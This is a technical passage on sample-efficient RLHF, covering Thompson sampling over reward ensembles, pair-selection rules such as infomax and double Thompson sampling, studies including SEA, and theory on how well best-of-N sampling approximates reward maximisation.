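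Choosing the most informative pair for an annotator means searching about 5 × 10^999 pairs when responses are 100 tokens long. Liu and colleagues' rule for paid annotation reduces this to two searches over single responses by fixing the first response before searching for the second. The second search maximises the variance of the predicted preference across the posterior, so every evaluation again needs all the members. This variance is at most 1/4, which occurs when half of the members give one response a probability of 1 of winning and the other half give it a probability of 0. Many meaningless sequences among the 10^500 may come close to that limit, so the exact solution may be one of them, and a rater's verdict on it would reveal little about good responses.

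### How theory assumes the problem away

Theorists usually assume an oracle, a subroutine that returns the maximiser, and don't count the computation it needs. Liu and colleagues note that bandit algorithms for large action sets often assume such an oracle for a score that is linear in the action. For a reward model with a linear head, the best direction in feature space is known to be along the weight vector, but we would still have to find a response that the backbone maps in that direction.

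Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, assume an oracle for multi-step decisions. In each round, their algorithm draws a function f from the posterior, gets the greedy policy for f from a "planning oracle", and has a rater compare that policy's behaviour with that of the previous round's policy. Each round needs only one new maximisation because it reuses the previous policy. They prove that the regret grows as √T, multiplied by factors for the number of steps and the complexity of the function class, and they identify computing the posterior as the bottleneck.

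That judgement makes sense for the functions they use. Their f is an action-value function, which gives the total future reward of an action if every later action is optimal. If we treat each token as an action, choosing tokens greedily takes 10 million evaluations, for 100,000 possible next tokens at each of 100 positions. But the value of the first token already reflects the best possible continuation. A reward-model ensemble instead scores complete responses, and converting one of its members into an exact action-value function requires the maximisation that the oracle was supposed to avoid.

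Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, spell the step out instead of assuming it. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026. It starts with a posterior fitted to existing comparisons, then repeats three operations:

1. Draw two reward functions, each with a model of how actions change the state, and compute the best policy for each pair.
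2. Run both policies and ask a rater which outcome is better.
3. Update the posterior.

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already used this pattern of two policies, each optimal for its own draw. PSPL computes the policies by value iteration, policy iteration or linear programming. These methods work because there are finitely many states and actions and the reward is a sum over steps, so the best choice at one step depends only on the current state and the best values at the next step.

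Text generation can be treated as a Markov decision process if the state is everything written so far and the whole reward is given at the last token. Each partial response is then a separate state, so there are about 10^495 states before the final token, and value iteration has to visit them all. For a fixed set of initial comparisons, PSPL's regret bound also grows in proportion to the number of states.

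Agnihotri and colleagues also offer a practical version, but it approximates only the posterior. It fits each drawn model to a random subset of the comparisons, with random shifts to the prior, much as ensemble sampling does for each member. The algorithm still computes the optimal policy for each fitted model, which is feasible in RiverSwim and MountainCar, the small control problems on which they tested it. They report higher rewards than Dueling Posterior Sampling in image generation too, where they treat the whole process of removing noise from an image as one sequence of steps. Exact planning over partly finished images is presumably impossible, so the regret bound doesn't explain that result.

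### Whether the exact maximiser is worth having

Suppose that at each position about 10 of the 100,000 tokens continue a text sensibly. Then 10^100 of the 10^500 possible 100-token sequences are readable, or one in 10^400. Raters compare readable responses, so their choices hardly constrain the reward model's scores for unreadable ones.

If the reward model's errors were independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, the largest error would be about 21σ among the readable sequences and 48σ among all sequences. A readable response would then score highest only if gibberish scored, on average, more than 26σ lower than readable text. Real errors come from one network and are strongly correlated, so the actual difference between the two largest errors is much smaller, but a larger search still makes it more likely that the top response owes its rank to error. Overoptimisation under best-of-N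 appears with thousands of samples, which cover a negligible fraction of the space.

The one-token searches are more reassuring. The candidates included code fragments, emoji, whitespace and control tokens, yet a 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", followed by "felicity" at 4.47 and "love" at 4.34. The exact maximiser is a sensible answer there, although it is unclear why capitals add 0.2 points. A single token leaves little room for the elaborate, strange texts that a longer search might find. Exhaustive search is also useful for auditing a reward model, even if users never see the top-scoring response. Christian and colleagues found that the models overvalue frequent tokens and give systematically low scores to references to some identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness.

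Bandit theory can justify showing gibberish to a rater if the prior allows that gibberish might be good, because the rater's rejection would lower the probability of every reward function that favoured it. But this uses up ratings to learn something developers already know, and which the reference model already reflects by giving gibberish a tiny probability. Liu and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a remedy for reward estimates that are unreliable away from the reference model's usual responses. Under the tilted distribution with β = 5, a response whose log-probability under the reference model is 100 nats lower than another's needs a reward 20 points higher to be equally likely.

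The penalty gives a more sensible target, but finding the single most likely response under the tilted distribution is no easier in general. At β = 0 it means finding the reference model's most probable text, a problem that Chen and colleagues proved NP-complete for recurrent networks of limited output length. Sampling from the reference model takes only one run of the network per token, so practical methods start with a set of sampled candidates or train a generator to produce high-scoring responses directly.

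## 2024 to 2026: Thompson sampling over sampled candidates

Thompson sampling becomes easy to run if the search covers only responses that a language model has already written. For a prompt x, the system samples a candidate set S of N responses, draws one ensemble member k, and chooses

y = argmax over y_i in S of r_k(x, y_i)

With N = 100, this search is as small as the ones in the bandit simulations. But it can only select a response from S, so the result depends on the model that proposes the candidates as well as on the ensemble.

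*Thomas* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combined a Bayesian reward network with Thompson sampling in synthetic environments. Three larger studies then applied reward ensembles to candidates from real language models and measured how many comparisons a system needs to reach a given quality.

### Double Thompson sampling with 100 candidates

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, left the language model unchanged and trained only a reward model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidates. An exploration rule picked two of them, and a simulated rater chose the better one. After every 32 comparisons the reward model took some more training steps, and the next batch began. They compared four rules:

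- Passive exploration takes two samples from the language model and ignores the reward model. This is the usual practice in RLHF.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and draws two of the 100 candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(r(x, y)/τ), where τ is a temperature.
- Infomax draws 30 members from the ensemble (with repeats), computes each one's win probability for all 4,950 pairs, and picks the pair whose win probability varies most.
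- Double Thompson sampling draws a member and takes its favourite candidate, then draws again and takes that member's favourite. If the two candidates coincide, it redraws the second, and after 30 failures it picks the second at random.

The last rule comes from a 2016 paper by Wu and Liu on bandits with pairwise feedback. *Duel-Evolve* (2026), which uses a language model's own comparisons to search for better answers, summarises the rule as two independent draws in which each candidate is drawn with its probability of being the best. If nine of ten ensemble members share a favourite and the first draw comes from those nine, the rule reaches the random fallback only about 4% of the time.

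The ensemble was a rough approximation to a posterior, even by the standards of ensemble sampling. It consisted of ten small heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on the frozen features of Gemini Nano. All ten trained on the same latest 3,200 comparisons, without bootstrapping, and a penalty pulled each head towards its own random starting weights. The penalty shrank in inverse proportion to the total number of comparisons collected, as a Bayesian prior's influence would if the heads were still training on all of them.

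To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. The simulated rater then compared each pick with a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano. The researchers averaged the results over five random seeds.

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing roughly a tenth of the comparisons to reach the quality that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses comparisons to learn about responses whether or not they could be the best. Boltzmann exploration, which uses a single reward model, worked best at low temperatures, where it nearly always picks the candidates with the highest scores. Several other variants with a single reward model did no better, so double Thompson sampling's lead over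 them is decent evidence that the ensemble's uncertainty was useful.

The gain from adding members levelled off at about ten, far below the numbers in the regret proofs. This supports the hope that real responses vary along relatively few directions. But the experiment trained only small heads on frozen features, so it doesn't show that ten members would be enough if the backbone were also trained.

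Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested joint predictions, which most work on reward uncertainty has not done. Random comparisons make a weak test because they are nearly unrelated, so the researchers picked two comparisons at random, drew repeatedly from those two to build a longer list, and scored the probability that the model assigned to all the outcomes on the list together. After 40,000 comparisons, the single reward model and the ensemble predicted individual outcomes about equally well, but the ensemble predicted the lists much better.

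One test prompt illustrates the effect on learning. Double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration ended up favouring different responses to it, and the simulated rater preferred double Thompson sampling's choice 57.5% of the time. The ensemble's average prediction at times favoured the wrong response, but its uncertainty range still included the right one, and it recovered, while the single reward model used by Boltzmann exploration did not.

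All the learning curves eventually flattened. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward model. A fixed proposer imposes another limit, since even a perfect reward model can only select the best of Gemini Nano's 100 responses.

### SEA and a proposer that learns

Liu and colleagues removed the second limit in SEA (Sample-Efficient Alignment), the practical version of their Thompson sampling algorithm. They call the original version intractable partly because of the posterior and the argmax. Their third reason is that a posterior over reward functions can't easily be turned into a language model, and users need a system that writes. SEA therefore trains a language model alongside the ensemble and also uses it to propose the candidates. For each prompt, it works as follows:

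1. Sample 20 candidates from the current language model.
2. Pick one of 20 reward heads at random. Its favourite candidate is the first response, y.
3. If the rater is a user, pick the second response in the same way, with a new head, until it differs from y. If the rater is a paid annotator, pick the candidate whose probability of beating y varies most across the heads.
4. Obtain a label, train the heads on the comparisons collected so far, and train the language model on the new pair.

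Both choices use the same 20 candidates. Liu and colleagues first write the search as sampling from the tilted distribution, with the drawn reward or the variance in the exponent. They then let β go to infinity, which over 20 samples means taking the candidate with the highest score.

For step 4, they tried three methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the tilted distribution, whose formula can be solved for the reward:

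r(x, y) = (1/β) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + (1/β) log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between two rewards. Substituting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

−log σ( (1/β) log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − (1/β) log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

SEA's heads have the same shape as in the earlier study and sit on a frozen backbone of 0.4 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues say that they hold each head near its random starting weights to keep the heads diverse, but their printed loss subtracts the distance from those weights. Minimising it would reward heads for moving away without limit, most easily in directions that the comparisons don't constrain. The loss that matches their description is

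Σ_k ( L(φ_k) + λ ‖φ_k − φ_k⁰‖ )

where φ_k holds the weights of head k, φ_k⁰ its starting weights and L the Bradley-Terry loss. They set λ to 0.5.

Training the language model on raters' labels pulls it towards responses that do well under the true reward, so candidates that only one or two heads score highly may become rare. Thompson sampling needs those candidates because they are where a drawn reward function differs from the average. After the first 1,000 comparisons, SEA therefore takes only 70% of the language model's training labels from the rater. The other 30% come from randomly drawn heads, which trains the language model to write responses that individual heads score highly. These artificial labels require no rater time, and the heads never train on them, so the ensemble can't directly reinforce its own mistakes.

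Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a limit of 50,000 comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model served as the rater. SEA beat both training on a fixed dataset and passive online training at every model size and with all three training methods. It reached the same win rate as passive online training with between a fifth and a half as many comparisons. The experiments mostly used the rule for paid annotators.

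Two rival methods, APL and XPO, also explore actively but have no reward ensemble. APL picks pairs using the rewards implied by the DPO formula. It clearly helped the 1-billion-parameter model but was almost no better than passive training at 6.9 billion parameters. XPO adds an optimism bonus to the loss. It gave a small improvement at the smallest size and none at the larger ones.

Liu and colleagues compared seven versions of SEA with the 1-billion-parameter model to find out which parts mattered. Choosing pairs with the ensemble beat passive sampling, and also training the language model on the heads' labels improved results further. The versions ranked in the same order when the final system also used the reward heads to pick the best of several responses. One version kept the language model fixed and trained only the heads, as Dwaracherla and colleagues had done. It stopped improving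 once the heads had converged, while the versions with a trained language model kept improving.

This is the clearest evidence that the model proposing the candidates matters. If that model is fixed, more comparisons can only improve the choice among much the same candidates. If a good response has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each sample, a set of 20 samples will contain it 2% of the time. If training raises that chance to 5%, the set will contain it 64% of the time.

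### Online updating and uncertainty at 9 billion parameters

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) moved to a larger language model and a wider range of prompts. Several of these researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had worked on the 2024 study of double Thompson sampling. They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, and 200,000 training prompts on subjects including coding, maths, science and summarisation. Their best algorithm used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard pipeline trained on 200,000 comparisons.

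Part of that tenfold saving has nothing to do with uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, which gradually change how the data arrive:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Updates | Pair sent to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial language model | Once, after all comparisons | Two random samples |
| Periodic | The latest language model | Retrained from the start every 25,600 comparisons | Two random samples |
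| Online | The current language model | A small step every 64 comparisons | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current language model | A small step every 64 comparisons | The pair out of 16 with the most variable win probability |

The periodic and online versions both did much better than the offline one, although neither estimates uncertainty. The fairest test of the ensemble is to compare the last two rows, which differ mainly in how pairs are chosen. Choosing them by variance brought a large additional improvement. Information-directed exploration also uses a small network in place of the reward model's linear head, but Asghari and colleagues report that the same change didn't help the other algorithms. The tenfold figure compares the last row with the first, so it includes the gain from updating online as well as the gain from choosing pairs by variance.

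The ensemble has 100 members, or particles, each with its own fixed prior network, as in Osband and colleagues' design. Together they add less than 5% to the model's size. A separate head, which gives a point estimate of the reward, trains together with the backbone, and the particles then train on the resulting features. The features can therefore improve as comparisons arrive, unlike those from the frozen backbones in the two earlier studies.

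No step in this algorithm is Thompson sampling in the strict sense, because the algorithm never draws one ensemble member and chooses according to it. It uses the 100 particles only to choose which of the 120 possible pairs goes to the rater, and the language model then learns from the single reward estimate.

That learning step also needed a repair. For a pair y and y′, the basic rule changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

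P(y beats y′ | x) − 1/2 + ε

where the reward model supplies the probability. With ε = 0, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a push of 0.2 upwards, and its rival gets an equal push downwards. Online training with this rule eventually made the language model much worse. Adding a small positive ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse. If ε were 0.05, the two pushes would be 0.25 up and 0.15 down. A plausible explanation is that pushing a response down moves its probability to other texts, some of them worse, while pushing a good response up has a more predictable effect. Both online versions include the nudge, so it contributes to the tenfold figure but can't explain the gap between them.

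The paper includes examples of the response pairs that high variance selects. One prompt asks whether a comment about water in food expresses a positive or negative sentiment. Among 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between them would provide no useful information. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.". Another prompt asks why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933, and the responses in its high-variance pair give the same answer with different supporting arguments.

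Asghari and colleagues produced these examples with an ensemble that had not been trained on any comparisons. All of its disagreement therefore came from random networks applied to the language model's features, and such networks disagree most about pairs of responses whose features are far apart. Early in training, choosing by variance probably amounts to choosing two dissimilar responses. The choice can reflect what the ensemble has learned from comparisons only later in training.

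The paper's most striking number is a projected 1,000-fold saving, with one million comparisons matching a billion in the offline pipeline. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate over the initial model, as a function of the number n of comparisons, with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

and chose a and b separately for each algorithm. If both curves hold, the saving grows as a power of n, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two values of b, minus one. A saving of 10 at 20,000 comparisons and 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the better algorithm. With a ratio of 1.8, the projected saving would be about 230.

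The curve also assumes that both algorithms approach a 100% win rate. The offline pipeline collects every response from the initial model, so its win rate may level off below that. In that case, no number of offline comparisons would match the better algorithm, and the ratio would be meaningless. A billion comparisons is 5,000 times the largest number in the experiment. The tenfold saving was measured, but other groups will find it hard to check because Asghari and colleagues deliberately leave out details needed to reproduce it.

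### Which pair to send

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling performed much better than infomax. In 2026, an overlapping team built its best system on the infomax rule, but it didn't test double Thompson sampling on the larger model, so its results don't show that the ranking has changed.

Liu and colleagues compared the rules within one system and found that the best one depends on the objective. Double Thompson sampling did best and choosing the most uncertain pair did worst when every response shown to a rater counted, as it does with live users. When only the final language model counted, their rule for annotators did best, followed by choosing the most uncertain pair and then double Thompson sampling.

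The earlier example with four equally likely reward functions and three responses shows how the rules differ. The table gives the chance that each rule compares each pair, the average reward of the responses shown, and the expected reward of the next greedy choice after the label is observed. Without any label, the greedy choice has an expected reward of 1.00.

| Rule | A with B | B with C | A with C | Reward shown | Reward of next choice |
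|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 | 1.18 |
| Two highest means | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.88 | 1.24 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 42% | 42% | 17% | 0.68 | 1.22 |
| SEA's rule for annotators | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Infomax | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.28 |

Infomax picks B and C, whose label has a variance of about 0.12 across the four functions, although A has the highest mean reward. The label is valuable because the greedy choice switches from A to whichever response wins. But the rater sees two responses that are worse on average than A.

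Infomax can also waste comparisons. Suppose we add two terrible responses, D and E. E scores −15 under every function, while D scores −5 under r₁, −25 under r₂ and −15 under the other two. The label for D against E has a variance of 0.125, slightly more than for B against C, so infomax selects D and E. The label distinguishes r₁ from r₂, but those two functions agree on A, B and C, so the best response stays as uncertain as before. Double Thompson sampling never picks D or E, because neither is the best under any function. SEA's rule for annotators avoids them too, because its first response is always the best under at least one function, and all four functions predict that this response would almost certainly beat D or E.

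This may explain why infomax worked in the newer study. Its candidates came from a language model that kept improving, so few of the 16 were likely to be as bad as D and E. In the 2024 study, infomax searched 4,950 pairs from a fixed, weaker model, with only ten heads to estimate each variance. The highest of thousands of noisy estimates is often high partly by luck. Luck matters much less in the newer study, which had 120 pairs and 100 particles.

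Both the 2024 study and SEA measured the quality of the final system, so their disagreement needs another explanation. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the comparisons only to train a reward model, which then picked the best of 100 responses. Comparisons between strong candidates are useful training data for that task. In SEA, the same pairs also train the language model. The DPO gradient contains the gradient of log π(y⁺ | x) minus the gradient of log π(y⁻ | x), and for two similar responses these nearly cancel. Liu and colleagues give this as one reason why double Thompson sampling, which tends to pair two good responses, trained the language model less efficiently.

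The uncertainty rule in SEA's comparison also differs slightly from infomax. It selects the pair whose score difference has the largest variance, and this variance, unlike the variance of a probability, has no upper limit. Suppose half of the members put B ahead of D by 5 points and the other half by 25. The variance of the score difference is 100, but every member gives B at least a 99% chance of winning, so a rater's answer would add almost no information and infomax on probabilities would not select the pair.

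A system can also mix the objectives. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a Laplace approximation and a parameter α to choose the second response. At α = 1, the second response comes from the strong candidates, and at α = 0, it is the candidate whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. A service with live users could keep α near 1, and a labelling project could lower it.

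### When random pairs do as well or better

Training a language model on the selected pairs can reverse the advantage of exploration rules. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared rules for selecting pairs from a pool of responses by 30 open-weight language models. An ensemble of small heads on a frozen backbone estimated the rewards, and a large language model supplied the labels. They then used each rule's pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, an ordinary reward model.

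| Rule | Average gain on four benchmarks, language model | Gain on RewardBench 2, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant. By that standard, infomax and double Thompson sampling were both worse than random pairs for training the language model. For training the reward model, infomax did about as well as random pairs, and double Thompson sampling did worse.

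The two rules in the bottom rows are new, and both are meant to select pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling takes the best candidate under one drawn reward function and the worst under another. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest plausible difference, given the ensemble's uncertainty. DPO produced better language models with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones. Double Thompson sampling found good responses, as it was designed to do, but two good responses made a weak training example.

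The pool probably exaggerates this effect. It mixes responses from small and large models from 12 families, so they differ much more in quality than 16 samples from a single language model. Unlike in SEA, the model being trained generated none of the candidates as it learned. The result also depends on the training method. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did remarkably well with two alternatives to DPO, but only on large datasets.

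Choosing the worst response under a sampled reward function makes sense only within a set of candidates, because the lowest-scoring of all possible texts would probably be gibberish.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found little benefit from active selection, even when the current language model proposed the candidates. The paper tested a rule of the same kind as APL, which picks the prompts on which the language model's responses are most varied, and then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by DPO. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, this rule hardly changed the win rate compared with random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was stability. When Gemma 2B trained for harmlessness against one of the judges, random selection lowered scores on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, because some runs collapsed,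 while active selection did not lower them.

The rule uses neither an ensemble nor a posterior, so the result is only weak evidence about infomax or Thompson sampling, but it agrees with SEA's experiments, in which APL's advantage disappeared at 6.9 billion parameters. It also shows that random pairs from a current language model are a strong baseline. Comparing active selection only with an offline pipeline can make gains from fresh samples look like gains from the selection rule.

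### Simulated raters

All of these experiments used simulated raters instead of humans. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a reward model built on Gemini Pro, and Asghari and colleagues used one built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both simulators had learned from human choices and were much larger than the models being trained, to reflect that people's preferences are more complex than a small reward model can represent. In each study, the same simulator labelled the comparisons and judged the final responses, so its biases count as correct in the evaluation, as a gold reward model's would.

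In both Google studies, the simulated choices also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, since the simulator computes two scores and draws the winner from the resulting probability. The learner therefore starts with the correct model of the rater's noise. In the 2024 study, the simulator would repeat its choice on the same pair only 62% of the time on average, about the rate expected if raters split 75 to 25 on every pair. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret this inconsistency as disagreement among a pool of raters.

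SEA's main experiments used a deterministic simulated rater. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, SEA still performed best, but the ranking of the other methods changed. APL learned quickly at first but then fell behind passive training, and XPO overtook APL. The ranking of exploration rules can therefore depend on the simulated rater.

Human annotators might also need more time for the pairs that these rules select. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge uncertain pairs than random ones. If people do too, a tenfold cut in comparisons would save less than 90% of the annotation cost. If each pair took three times as long, for example, the saving would be 70%.

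## 2022 to 2026: how well best-of-N replaces the argmax

Best-of-N doesn't look for the highest-scoring text that exists. It looks for a response near the top of what the reference model would write anyway, and this is a much easier search. Suppose we rank the reference model's responses to a prompt by reward. Each sample misses the top fraction q with probability 1 − q, so

P(at least one of N samples is in the top q) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

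With N = 100, the chance that at least one sample falls in the top 1% is 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 samples, and reaching the top fraction q with the same probability takes about 3/q. The required number of samples doesn't depend on vocabulary size or response length, so a few hundred can be useful even when there are 10^500 possible sequences.

However, the top 1% is relative to this model's own output. If the model writes some response one time in a million, we need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it, however good it is. Most individual texts are far rarer than that. If the model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 50%, the whole response has a probability of about 10^−30. Best-of-N works only because many different texts are about equally good, so together they have a reasonable probability.

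### What more samples buy

The extra reward from the top 1% depends on how widely the rewards vary. The table gives rewards in standard deviations above the reference model's average, assuming they are normally distributed.

| N | Top fraction reached with 95% probability | Expected reward of the best | KL bound (nats) | Highest expected reward possible at that KL | Win rate against one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
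| 4 | 53% | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 80% |
| 16 | 17% | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.51 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.24 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.85 | 8.21 | 4.05 | 99.99% |

Going from 100 samples to 1,000 adds 0.7 standard deviations, and the next tenfold increase adds 0.6.

The win rate is the chance that the chosen response beats a single ordinary sample. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is at most N/(N + 1). Best-of-N draws N samples and its opponent draws one. Each of these N + 1 samples is equally likely to have the highest score, so the opponent has it one time in N + 1. Ties bring the win rate below this limit. Beyond N = 16 the win rate can increase only slightly, while the expected reward keeps rising.

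These figures are all based on scores from the reward model used for selection, so they measure how well best-of-N maximises those scores, whether or not the scores are accurate.

### How far best-of-N moves from the reference model

Let u be the share of reference samples that a response outscores. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N samples has a u below t only if all N do, which has probability t^N, so its density is N u^(N−1). Best-of-N therefore makes a response N u^(N−1) times as likely as the reference model does, and

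KL = ln N + (N − 1) × E(ln u) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

because the average of ln u is −1/N under that density. Gao and colleagues used this formula in 2022 to place best-of-N and reinforcement learning on the same axis, and many later papers copied it.

Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. The derivation treats rewards as continuous, so that no two samples ever coincide. When the possible responses are finite in number and have different scores, the exact probability of a response y is

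π_N(y | x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

where F(y) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. In the running example, with A, B and C equally likely and r₁ doing the scoring, the best of four samples is B 80% of the time, A 19% and C 1%. The KL divergence is 0.56 nats, against 0.64 from the formula. At N = 100 the formula gives 3.62 nats, but the true value is stuck at ln 3, or 1.10, because the choice is already B nearly every time.

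The formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the chance that two samples are identical. For N = 100, a collision chance below one in two million keeps the error under 0.01 nats. Long, open-ended answers should easily meet that condition, but short factual ones don't. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already far off at N of about 20. They offer a better estimate that uses the reference model's probability for the selected response. Published curves that use the old formula place best-of-N too far from the reference model, so they understate its reward at a given distance.

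### Best-of-N beside the tilted distribution

Both distributions reweight the reference model, but best-of-N uses the weight N u^(N−1), which depends only on rank, and the tilted distribution uses exp(β r), which depends on the size of the reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out which distribution has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. It is a tilted distribution with the rank in place of the reward, so its weights are proportional to exp(c u), and its win rate is

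1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

For N = 2, best-of-N wins 66.7% of the time, and the optimum at the same KL divergence wins 67.6%. This is about the largest gap between the two. At N = 16, the win rates are 94.12% and 94.13%.

If rewards are normally distributed, the ordinary tilted distribution raises expected reward by β standard deviations at a KL divergence of β²/2, which is the largest increase possible at that divergence. Best-of-N achieves between 91% and 95% of this increase in the table above. But it has a higher win rate than the tilted distribution, at about 94% compared with 91% when the KL divergence is 1.84 nats.

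The two methods differ much more in how strongly they can push. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives, under strong assumptions, a tilted distribution that approximates best-of-N. For rewards with standard deviation σ, its β is

β ≈ (1/σ) ( √(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2 √(2 ln N)) )

With σ = 1, this gives a β of 2.4 for N = 100 and 3.1 for N = 1,000. Best-of-N therefore takes little compute to stand in for a mild tilt, but it is impractical for a strong one, since matching β = 5 would take about three million samples.

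Gui and colleagues see best-of-N's indirect control of the KL divergence as an advantage, because it doesn't require estimating the divergence. Reinforcement learning has to estimate it from samples while optimising against that estimate, and may exploit the estimate's errors. They also found large differences in response length that the measured KL divergence did not reflect, so responses from two systems with the same measured divergence can read very differently.

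### When the reward model is wrong

Suppose the true rewards of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. The reward model scores them correctly, except that one sample in 10,000 is a flawed response with a true reward of 0 and a score of 1.

| Rule | Chance of choosing the flawed response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.01% | 0.40 |
| Best of 10 | 0.1% | 0.73 |
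| Best of 100 | 1.0% | 0.78 |
| Best of 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.72 |
| Best of 10,000 | 63% | 0.29 |

The reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples is only 0.01, yet the best of 10,000 is worse than a single sample.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this pattern into a theorem. They fix a prompt, let true and predicted rewards range from 0 to some maximum, and write ε² for the reward model's mean squared error on samples from the reference model. They then compare best-of-N with any better policy π* that we might wish to match. How hard π* is to match depends on the coverage coefficient

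C = Σ_y π*(y | x)² / π_ref(y | x)

If π* draws only from the top 1% of the reference model's responses, in their original proportions, C is 100. A large C means poor coverage, since the reference model rarely generates the responses that π* generates.

With a maximum reward of 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N's expected reward falls short of π*'s by at most

C/N + ε √N

The first term is the risk that none of the N samples is as good as a response from π*, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term comes from the reward model's errors. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as the reference model does, so the mean squared error on the responses it selects is at most N ε², and the average error is at most √N ε.

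Choosing N to balance the two terms leaves a shortfall of order (C ε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N can improve on this ε^(2/3) rate in general. They also prove that any method that only draws samples and scores them has a worst-case shortfall of at least ¼ √(C ε²). This lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε, so a reward model with a tenth of the error would cut the best possible shortfall tenfold, but would cut best-of-N's shortfall only 4.6-fold. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best-of-N bound has a minimum of 0.41, at about 740 samples, while √(C ε²) is 0.10.

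The weakness of best-of-N is that raising N to find better responses also reduces protection against errors in the reward model.

### Why another analysis finds best-of-N optimal

A year later, Sriraman and Block (2026) reached a much more favorable conclusion about best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block co-wrote both papers, which prove theorems about different quantities.

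| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Expected true reward | Win rate against a reference sample, judged by true reward |
| Error of the reward model | Mean squared error, ε² | Chance e of ordering two reference samples wrongly |
| Distance of π* from the reference model | Coverage coefficient C | Excess E_M: the part of π*'s probability that exceeds M times the reference model's |
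| Smallest worst-case shortfall for any method | √(C ε²) | Minimum over M of M e + E_M |
| Best-of-N with the best N | (C ε²)^(1/3) | The same minimum, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with a very large N | Fails | Fails |

The upper bound of Sriraman and Block for best-of-N is, up to a constant,

N e ln(1/e) + E_M, with M = N / ln(1/e)

This has the same form as the earlier bound, with one term that grows with N and one that shrinks. The logarithm appears because N has to be somewhat larger than M for the samples to almost certainly include a suitable response. They also prove that some problems need about M samples even with a perfect reward model, so a better selection rule would not remove the need for sampling.

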